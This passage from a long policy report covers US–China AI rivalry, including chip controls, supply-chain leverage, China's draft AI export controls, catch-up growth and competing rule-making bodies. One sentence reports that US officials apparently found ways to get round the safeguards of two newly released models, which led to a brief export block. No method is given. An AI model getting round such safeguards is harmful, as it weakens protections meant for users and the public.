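Chinese factories aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the kind of machine that ASML won't sell to China, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. If the factories reach their target by 2028, the argument that controls speed up self-sufficiency will look much stronger. For now, there is better evidence that the controls slow Chinese laboratories than that they have given China a chip industry it would not otherwise have had.

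### What does China say it wants?

Official Chinese plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council set out an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into manufacturing, science, health care, education and government. The council aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. According to Chan, the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) gives priority to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls, particularly on chips. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

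The leaders of Chinese laboratories talk much more like their American competitors. Liang has said that DeepSeek's aim is AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the final goal.

The official record is also a little less clear than Chan suggests. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the city of Beijing issued a policy to promote it the next month. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. Readers can therefore take these documents as evidence that China is racing to AGI or as plans for better chatbots, depending on what they already believe.

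In their main published plans, the White House measures success by the size of the American AI ecosystem, and Beijing measures it by how widely China uses AI. Neither plan makes AGI the test of success. Both countries have companies that want AGI. The two governments may therefore have fairly similar goals, and so may the two groups of companies, but the governments' goals differ somewhat from the companies'.

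### Several races, or one race with too few chips?

Chan argues that China is running several races at once. One is to get good results from little compute. Another is for adoption at home and abroad. Chinese open-weight models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and the American company Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A third is to put AI into cars, drones, phones and robots. Chan told Congress that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI.

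Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, also rejects the idea of one contest with one winner. *The Myth of the AI Race*, his January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. The figures on inputs support him. The United States leads in chips and money, China leads in power stations and factories, and neither is likely to gain the other's advantages within a few years.

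Others think that Beijing wants to reach the frontier as much as Washington does but lacks the chips. Anthropic describes the Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. Chan's own evidence gives this view some support. He says that Chinese laboratories work so hard on efficiency "largely out of necessity", so they may still have the same goal as American ones. Moonshot built a very large model when it could. Its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and was the largest open-weight model when it appeared.

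If Beijing were determined to reach AGI first, it would probably gather the country's scarce chips in one or two laboratories. It has not visibly done so. Dozens of companies compete for the chips and use many of them to answer customers' questions. Beijing might also stop companies from giving away their best models. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves, but they could be doing so to earn more money rather than on Beijing's orders. Beijing could be running a secret programme, but it would need so many of China's advanced chips that other companies would probably notice the shortage.

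The available evidence therefore favours Chan's reading of what the Chinese government is doing now, but it is weaker evidence of what the government would do with more chips. His reading would also become less reassuring if AGI looked close, because a government that sees AI mainly as a tool for industry could change its mind within months, and the laboratories it would turn to are already trying to build AGI.

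### Who gains from talk of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 that calling AI development a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese drive to reach superintelligence first. In April 2026 he and several colleagues described technology companies as power brokers in the rivalry. If that is right, the companies both compete on their countries' behalf and influence what governments believe they are competing for.

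Some companies cite the race when asking for policies they want. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America could lose to China if copyright law stopped American companies from training models on protected works. Nvidia and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry about whether China should have American chips, and each conclusion suits the company that reached it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that America will stay ahead only if developers everywhere, including in China, build on American chips. Anthropic wants Washington to keep those chips out of China.

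Chinese companies can also benefit from the rivalry with the United States. Huawei, for example, gains customers and state support from the belief that China must stop depending on American technology. Officials in both countries can cite a foreign threat to win larger budgets.

An interested party may still be right, and AI companies know things about their models that outsiders do not, so ignoring them would throw away some of the best evidence. It makes sense to check their claims against the judgments of people with less to gain. Chan accepts that the United States leads in compute, even though he thinks Washington should put most of its effort into other policies. CAISI's tests support the claim that American models are ahead by months, although CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the contest. The claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI first has no comparable support.

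## What hold would the leading states have over the rest?

The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, but most other countries are well behind both and buy what they need from one or the other. A supplier that is hard to replace can raise its prices, attach conditions or stop selling. The leading states could therefore gain power over the rest without fighting them or growing faster economically.

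The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade gives one state power over another in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both sides lose when trade stops, but the side that would lose less can threaten to stop it. In 1938 Bulgaria sent well over half of its exports to Germany, while Germany sent only about 1 percent of its exports to Bulgaria, so Bulgaria had to take German wishes seriously. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman added that traffic on many modern networks, such as bank payment systems and the internet, passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can shut others out or watch what passes through, as Britain did with its telegraph cables.

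### Who could cut off whom?

| Link | Main suppliers | Who could cut off whom | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and gallium | China | China could cut off makers of chips, magnets and motors almost anywhere. | Within months, as stocks run out |
| Chip-design software | Mostly American companies | The United States could hold up foreign chip designers. | Within months |
| Machines that print chips | ASML, in the Netherlands | The Dutch government could stop sales to any chipmaker, including TSMC. | Slowly, because installed machines keep working while spare parts last |
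| Manufacture of AI chips | TSMC, in Taiwan | Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply, including Nvidia's. | Within months for new data centres |
| Fast memory | Mostly South Korean companies | South Korea could hold up Nvidia and its customers. | Within months |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and other American designers | The United States could stop sales to any country. | Slowly, because a chip runs for years |
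| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | The United States could cut off foreign companies and governments. | At once |
| Frontier models | American and Chinese companies | Either state could cut off its companies' foreign customers. | At once, unless they have downloaded the model |

Governments have already used several of these links against one another. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Magnets made with them soon ran short, and Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week. In late May the US government told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. Both governments eased their restrictions that summer.

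Washington has a say over where the Dutch company ASML sends its best machines because their light source comes from San Diego. Taiwan could do more damage with a single decision than anyone else, but it relies on American weapons, and TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip sales to South Africa, a much smaller customer, after South Africa downgraded Taiwan's office there, but it suspended the limits within days.

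Cloud companies can cut off a customer much faster than chipmakers can. In July 2025 the European Union put sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email as a precaution, although India had imposed no sanctions of its own. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Officials had reportedly found ways to get round the models' safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, and foreign customers began to regain access the next day (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).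 Few of them can have suffered much, because they lost the two models for less than three weeks and could use older or rival ones. Washington was acting on security concerns and was not demanding anything from another government, but it could use the same power to make demands.

### China's draft export controls

China's government is preparing similar powers over its own AI. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. They would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure.

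China's export restrictions matter more to foreign customers. Chan Ho-Him of the Associated Press reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) that they could apply to any model with at least two trillion parameters, which would include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. The restrictions also cover some designs for AI processors and memory chips.

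The draft exempts technology that is already public, such as open-source releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them over the internet. A foreign company could therefore keep using a large Chinese model hosted in China, but it might need Beijing's permission to run a new one on its own machines. This would help Beijing keep foreign customers dependent on China, if it wanted to.

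The commerce ministry gave different reasons. It said the controls would protect national security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and did not target any country. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who points out that a control is usually not a ban. The draft does not prove that Beijing plans to coerce anyone. But China also justified its rare-earth licences on national security grounds, and within weeks they had given it leverage over Washington.

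### Is AI an imperial technology?

Four days after the Chinese draft, Foreign Affairs published an essay by Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt arguing that the United States and China are building a new kind of empire. In Huxiu's translation, they define an empire as a political body with authority over large territories and peoples that have not explicitly consented to it. They write that China is building its empire by state plan, while the American one has grown out of private capital, light regulation and improvised export controls.

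Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt call AI an imperial technology partly because it depends on scarce resources. For decades companies could copy software at almost no cost, but a frontier model needs such large amounts of energy, minerals, chips and capital that a country below some minimum cannot compete. AI also has a centre and a periphery. A few American and Chinese companies control the best models and take most of the profit. Elsewhere, governments run public services on models they cannot inspect, and companies build products on interfaces that the owners could reprice or shut off overnight. The periphery supplies minerals from Congo and Indonesia, and workers in Kenya and the Philippines label training data for a few dollars an hour. The three writers compare this to a plantation economy.

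Their account of who depends on whom is accurate, and Vashistha (2026) makes a similar complaint in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objecting that most of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. But "empire" is a strong word for a relationship that most customers entered by choice and can still leave. Countries on the periphery can also act for themselves. Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, stopped exporting it in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled. But cobalt is used mainly in batteries, so this worried carmakers much more than AI laboratories.

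The essay's other main claim, as the introduction to the translation puts it, is that a great power can combine any two of technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to afford all three. Its cautionary example is Britain after 1945, which had war debts and a new welfare state. The American government already spends more on interest (about $881 billion in 2024) than on defence (about $874 billion). Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt therefore think the contest may depend less on who reaches AGI first than on who can pay for the race.

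The economist Andrew Watt replied that a state that borrows in its own currency does not face a crushing burden, though it needs prudent policy. He is right that the United States cannot run out of dollars, but it can run short of workers, electricity and voter support. American history fits both views. In the 1960s the United States paid for the moon landings, the Vietnam War and new health insurance for the old and poor at the same time. The strain helped force it to stop exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, but it remained the leading power. Private investors also pay for most American AI, so AI does not compete with pensions for tax money the way battleships did. If AGI raised growth as much as its supporters expect, the government could afford far more of everything.

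Schmidt could profit if governments decided to spend more on the contest, since he ran Google for a decade, was an early investor in Anthropic and founded a company that makes military drones. He also chaired the commission that shaped much of Washington's thinking on AI and security. Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, sees an excellent case for calling Schmidt the most influential American foreign policy thinker of the early 21st century. The warnings about debt in Schmidt's essay are less obviously in his interest, which makes them more credible.

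### What can middle powers do?

A country can have excellent access to AI without having any control over it. In *The Two Empires of AI*, Tugendhat and Ahlberg reserve the word "sovereignty" for a country's ability to design, train, run and secure its own foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on. Most middle powers will not be sovereign by that standard soon, so they have to choose which kind of dependence to accept.

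The United Arab Emirates has bought mainly from the United States. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and gave up its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 Washington approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best. In return, the Emirates could offer cheap energy and a great deal of capital. The country got chips that many others cannot buy, but it needs American permission for the next shipment and would now find it harder to turn to China.

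Countries can avoid some of this dependence by using open-weight models. In April 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 briefly led the open-weight rankings, and Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that anyone can download it free and adapt it to any language. Nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already copied. But the user still needs chips to run it, may not be able to find its hidden flaws, and has no guarantee of a successor. Beijing could restrict later releases under its draft controls, or Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could decide to charge for them.

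Building its own models is expensive even for the European Union. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and find Europe unprepared for it. European companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, its start-ups attract a small share of AI investment, its electricity costs much more than America's, and little of the top talent works there. On its present course, Europe risks having to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and becoming marginal.

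Europe's models are not much further behind the frontier than China's. The more serious difference is that Europe may lack the state backing, engineers and industrial base that allow China to keep following the frontier.

Negele and colleagues recommend that the president of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness. It would examine how Europe could benefit from AGI without losing its independence, prepare its institutions for rapid change, and contribute to international stability. They also suggest building the capacity to follow frontier AI and strengthening Europe's place in the supply chain. A report is a modest response to the danger they describe. Draghi's was widely admired, but a year later, by one count, European institutions had fully carried out only about a tenth of its recommendations.

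Several countries could also pool their money and chips. European governments pooled money to set up Airbus in 1970, but it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Three decades would be far too slow for AI, and the partners would have to agree on who gets the data centres and who may use the models in a crisis.

Watt thinks Europe might instead concentrate on using AI, if it keeps or develops "chokeholds" that would make a supplier hesitate to cut it off. ASML is the obvious one, but Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main sources of leverage give it limited influence. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from supplying TSMC, for example, Europe would damage the source of its own chips. Using leverage also invites retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from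 Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of parts, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

### How far behind could poorer countries fall?

Poorer countries have fewer of these options. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) warns that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind. Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker, explains in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) that this could happen even if neither power cut anyone off. By its figures, income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The technology of the Industrial Revolution did reach Mali, but so slowly that the gap widened.

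The analysis assumes that AI speeds up growth in the richest economies and that poorer ones adopt it some years later. As in Davidson's equation, a fixed delay in years then produces a wider income gap as growth rises. If a leader grows at 2 percent a year, a country ten years behind has 82 percent of its income. At 5 percent growth the follower has 61 percent, and at 18 percent it has 19 percent.

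Low wages are one cause of the delay. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, and the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker costs $2,000, and the employer would lose $48,000. The model turns this difference into a number of years:

- lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

A worker in Seattle costs 32.5 times as much as one in Lilongwe, so after a robot becomes worth buying in Seattle, its cost has to halve about five more times before it is worth buying in Lilongwe. If costs halve every three years, that takes about 15 years. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans, often lack reliable electricity, and have less of the office work that AI can already do.

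Coefficient Giving uses a lag of ten years, based partly on a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. They found that new technologies reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but the gap in how intensively people use them has grown. In the central scenario, the rich economies automate everything over 15 years and end up growing at 18 percent a year. After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China, where 5.4 billion people live, is much higher than it is now, but about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag.

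The gap between rich and poor countries might stay the same, or close because growth in the rich countries slows down. Poorer countries might also grow faster than rich ones and catch up, as South Korea did in the twentieth century. If growth in the leading economies kept accelerating, the gap would widen faster and faster, and whoever was ahead might set the rules permanently.

The result depends heavily on the 18 percent figure, which is far above what most economists expect. It also assumes that robots can do nearly all physical work. If they can't, countries with many young workers could specialise in that work and do much better. The Mali comparison is only an illustration, because estimates of African incomes in 1800 are little more than guesses and slow adoption was far from the only cause of Mali's poverty. The claim that the gap would widen is more reliable than the estimate of how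 much, since it requires only faster growth in the leading countries and delayed adoption elsewhere. A country that had fallen so far behind would also have little to bargain with for chips or models.

### When would a threat to cut supplies work?

Customers who expect a supplier to threaten them look for substitutes. In July 2019, during a quarrel over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers found other suppliers and helped local ones to expand, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. After China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan financed a mining company in Australia. Japan took a decade to cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, and it remained exposed in the meantime.

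A country that lost access to the best American models could switch to Chinese ones or to the best model it could download. Based on the average lag since January 2026, the switch would set it back about four months, as long as it had enough chips. An American threat to cut off access would be far more serious if closed models moved years ahead or if companies stopped releasing model weights. Controls on chips are harder to escape because China, the only likely alternative supplier, cannot yet make enough for itself.

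American technology companies also need foreign customers, whose revenue helps pay for their data centres. Each cut-off gives other customers a reason to pay for a second supplier. Rare threats with limited demands are therefore likely to work better than frequent threats with large ones. Farrell thinks the American belief in combining AI with control of the world's chokepoints is already crumbling.

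AGI could make dependence on AI suppliers much deeper than it is today. A company that loses a chatbot can usually go back to the way it worked before. But if a country had handed most of its office work to rented AGI, the people who used to do that work would have moved on, and new ones would take years to train. The supplier could stop the tax office, the hospitals and the banks all at once. A government might concede a great deal before it risked finding out whether the supplier would carry out such a threat.

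## Who would write the world's rules for AI?

A country that can cut off another's chips or models can win a particular dispute. Writing the world's rules for AI is harder, because many governments and companies would have to follow them even without being threatened. Gilpin expected the dominant state to write the rules, but when Britain was dominant it did so only in some fields, and usually more easily with weak countries than strong ones.

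### Four ways to make a rule

Governments can sign a treaty or set up an organisation. This gives small states a voice, but no state has to join. In September 2024 the United States, Britain and the European Union signed a treaty on AI drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed* noted that Russia and many major countries in Asia and the Middle East had not signed. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including three Council members. Almost two years later, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, found that no signatory had ratified it.

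Engineers can also agree on technical standards. These are voluntary, but members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards, so a standard can become law in countries that had no part in writing it. Having a huge market does not guarantee that a country can get its own standard adopted internationally. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use a Chinese security method called WAPI instead of the one in ordinary Wi-Fi. American chipmakers and the US government objected, China suspended the requirement, and in 2006 the world's national standards bodies voted against making WAPI an international standard.

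Lawmakers in a large market can pass a law that applies only there, and companies can spread it by following it in other countries too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the seat of the EU's main institutions. After the EU required phones to have a common charging port, Apple changed its iPhones everywhere, because making two versions would have cost more than it was worth.

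Exporters can build rules into what they sell. A chip licence can forbid resale to China, and a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2024 Meta released models that could interpret images, under a licence that excluded companies based in the EU.

Leading in AI models helps a country set rules most when the rules come with the product, because buyers may have no better alternative. It also helps the country shape technical standards if other companies copy the leader's methods. But it gives a government no extra vote in an international organisation, and a large market's influence over the rules depends on how much its people buy, regardless of who invented the product.

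### What the rivals had to offer in late 2026

| Programme | Who has joined | What binds them | What it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI exports and the Pax Silica coalition | About two dozen countries in Pax Silica | No legal duty, only the hope of American technology and investment | Brought some mineral suppliers closer to Washington |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six American companies | A public promise | Set deadlines for safety teams and outside auditors |
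| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 countries have signed | A treaty, once three of them have ratified it | Gave China a forum, but has produced no rules |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Open to all UN members | Nothing | Brought governments together to talk |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU countries, and companies that sell there | Law, with fines | Made developers document and test powerful models |

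#### The American programmes

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), it promotes "full-stack" exports, which combine chips, models, applications and the systems that connect them. A foreign ministry that bought the whole package would accept many American technical choices at once and find it expensive to change suppliers.

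Jeffrey Ding, writing in ChinAI, calls an all-American or all-Chinese stack fanciful because companies combine parts from both countries. His objection is strong if the aim is to keep all foreign technology out. But Washington can gain influence without a purely American product, as long as buyers depend on enough American parts that they want to keep its goodwill.

Pax Silica, which Washington launched in late 2025, tries to bring other governments into the arrangement. Its members, which include Japan, Australia and South Korea, are supposed to cooperate on supplies of minerals, chips and AI models, and to move towards shared export controls. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to 35 countries, some of them outside the coalition. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warned the countries that they could not also belong to rival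 initiatives, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It has minerals that both sides want, so it has little reason to choose between them until it is forced to. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether it would change the wording. The State Department's draft ultimatum suggests that American technology is not enough to win these countries' loyalty.

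The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers safety inside American companies. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026, a week after he rejected international regulation of AI at the United Nations. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

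Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for their internal controls due by the end of January. The auditors will therefore be in place before anyone has settled what they should check. No foreign government signed the Accord or has a say in it. It could still matter abroad, because people in most countries use these companies' products and would benefit if the audits found a dangerous fault.

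#### China's organisation

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI action plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. It called for shared computing infrastructure, open-source software, common standards and a central role for the United Nations, but no country had to sign it. In the same speech, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes it as a counterpart for developing countries to an existing partnership linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

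Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Nine more had joined by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). India did not join, and The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) warned that this could leave it isolated when others agree on norms.

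According to Magliveras's analysis of what its members agreed to, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to spread access to AI, match countries that need technology with countries that supply it, and coordinate national rules and technical standards. Its council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 did, 18 votes would be enough.

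The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could therefore start work with so few members that two could take decisions for an organisation with "World" in its name. Beijing Daily reported that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. China was the first member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

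For now, China mainly offers its partners practical help. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Spread evenly over the other 37 signatories, that would be 27 people per country per year. This is useful to a small government with few AI specialists, but it won't change a country's economy much.

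Beijing's main principle is "digital sovereignty". In a position paper quoted by Stanciuc, it wrote that all countries may "independently choose their paths" in digital technology. Many governments like this idea for their own reasons. Kenya, a founding member of WAICO, and Rwanda already have laws that keep certain data inside their borders, according to Scott's *Beyond the Space Race*. But a principle that lets each government decide for itself produces few common rules. Washington rejects international regulation of AI, and Beijing promises not to interfere in how others use it, so neither of the two leaders in AI is offering the world demanding rules.

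#### The United Nations

Unlike Pax Silica and WAICO, the UN includes nearly every country, but its AI bodies have no power. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to summarise the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments can discuss it. The panel has 40 experts and must not tell governments what to do. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

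The Global Dialogue held its first session in July. Magliveras argues that these bodies cannot produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He thinks this leaves an opening for WAICO, whose proposals might become the starting point if the UN ever drafted one. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, calling WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. Guterres also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", although China alone proposed WAICO and will host it.

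The scientific panel could still have some influence. The UN's climate panel can't set emissions limits either, but governments use its findings when they negotiate. But climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while the best evidence about frontier models belongs to a few companies, and the AI panel can't make them share it.

### Can Europe make rules without the best models?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed binding law on AI in any large market, although European companies' models trail the most advanced ones. It bans a few uses, such as most systems that score people's social behaviour, and sets requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It also covers large general models. If a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model could cause serious harm across society. The developer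 must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

The AI Act has changed how American companies behave. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to both.

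How far such rules spread depends on whether a company can make a separate version for Europe. It can easily change what European customers see, or keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with its image models, but training a frontier model twice is hard. Once a company has tested a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the Commission, customers in Brazil and Japan benefit too. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules about how companies develop models than for rules about how customers use them.

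Other governments may also copy the law itself, as they did with the EU's 2018 data protection rules. Those rules influenced laws on several continents, including China's 2021 privacy law. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also sets stricter rules for high-impact uses.

But Europe's dependence on American technology makes its rules easier to attack. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries that kept digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November the Commission proposed delaying many of the requirements for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. American pressure was at most one of the causes, because European companies had also asked for a delay and the technical standards they needed were late.

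The EU shows that a rule-maker does not need the best models if it has customers the companies want to keep. So far, the American lead has mostly helped Washington resist foreign rules, but other countries have not adopted American rules as a result. The strictest legal duties on American frontier models come from Brussels and American states such as California.

### What a nuclear lead bought

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had by far the world's largest economy. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

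The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections settled later. It also expected the Americans and their friends to have a majority in the new authority. In December the Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might have rejected any plan that required inspections. Either way, the United States was the only country with the bomb and still could not get its main rival to accept its rules.

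The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. About 190 states eventually joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

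The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the United States no special status for building the bomb first. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China did so 19 years after the United States and got the same legal status when it joined the treaty in 1992. If governments wrote similar rules for AGI, a country that developed it a year later than the first might benefit from them just as much, provided it did so before the cutoff.

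The United States gained influence over nuclear rules as a supplier and protector. In the mid-1970s it pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. South Korea gave in because it needed American loans for reactors and American troops for its defence. After India tested a device in 1974, the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, met privately in London and agreed on conditions for selling nuclear equipment, without giving the buyers a vote.

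Chip controls are more like those exporters' meetings than like the Baruch Plan. A country ahead in AGI could offer access to its systems in return for promises about how others would use them. AGI would be a better bargaining tool than the bomb, since almost every government would want it for ordinary purposes, such as medicine and tax collection. But the offer would be worth much less if a rival supplied something nearly as good without conditions, as Chinese companies do now with their open-weight models.

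### Many hands or few

Who writes the rules may also depend on how many projects can build AGI. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report, Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight possible futures and conclude that the outcome depends crucially on how centralised development is. RAND's summary, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), calls one future "Cold War 2" and another "The New '90s", after the decade in which the United States had no equal.

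Centralisation matters for rules because the parties to an agreement must be able to keep it. If two governments each controlled their country's only serious AGI project, they could agree on a rule and enforce it at home, as the nuclear powers could. If hundreds of companies and universities had AGI, a treaty between the United States and China would leave most of the systems outside either government's direct control. If only one country had AGI, it could offer terms that other countries would struggle to refuse.

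Development in 2026 falls between the extremes of these scenarios, which are not forecasts. A handful of private companies build the most capable models, which favours control by a few governments, but anyone can download good models a few months later. The gap between closed and open-weight models may therefore be a better indicator of who could write the rules than the gap between the United States and China.

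### Do a country's values travel with its technology?

Supporters of an American victory usually believe that an AI order led by China would be less free. Anthropic warns that if Chinese AI keeps pace with America's, authoritarian leadership in the technology could entrench repression around the world. Ding accepts that AI surveillance is a real concern, but he thinks this conclusion repeats in reverse the old mistake of expecting the internet to make authoritarian countries free. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. Drexel makes the same point about China. Yoo and Mueller see no more reason to expect Chinese infrastructure to make a government repressive if it has not already embraced authoritarianism.

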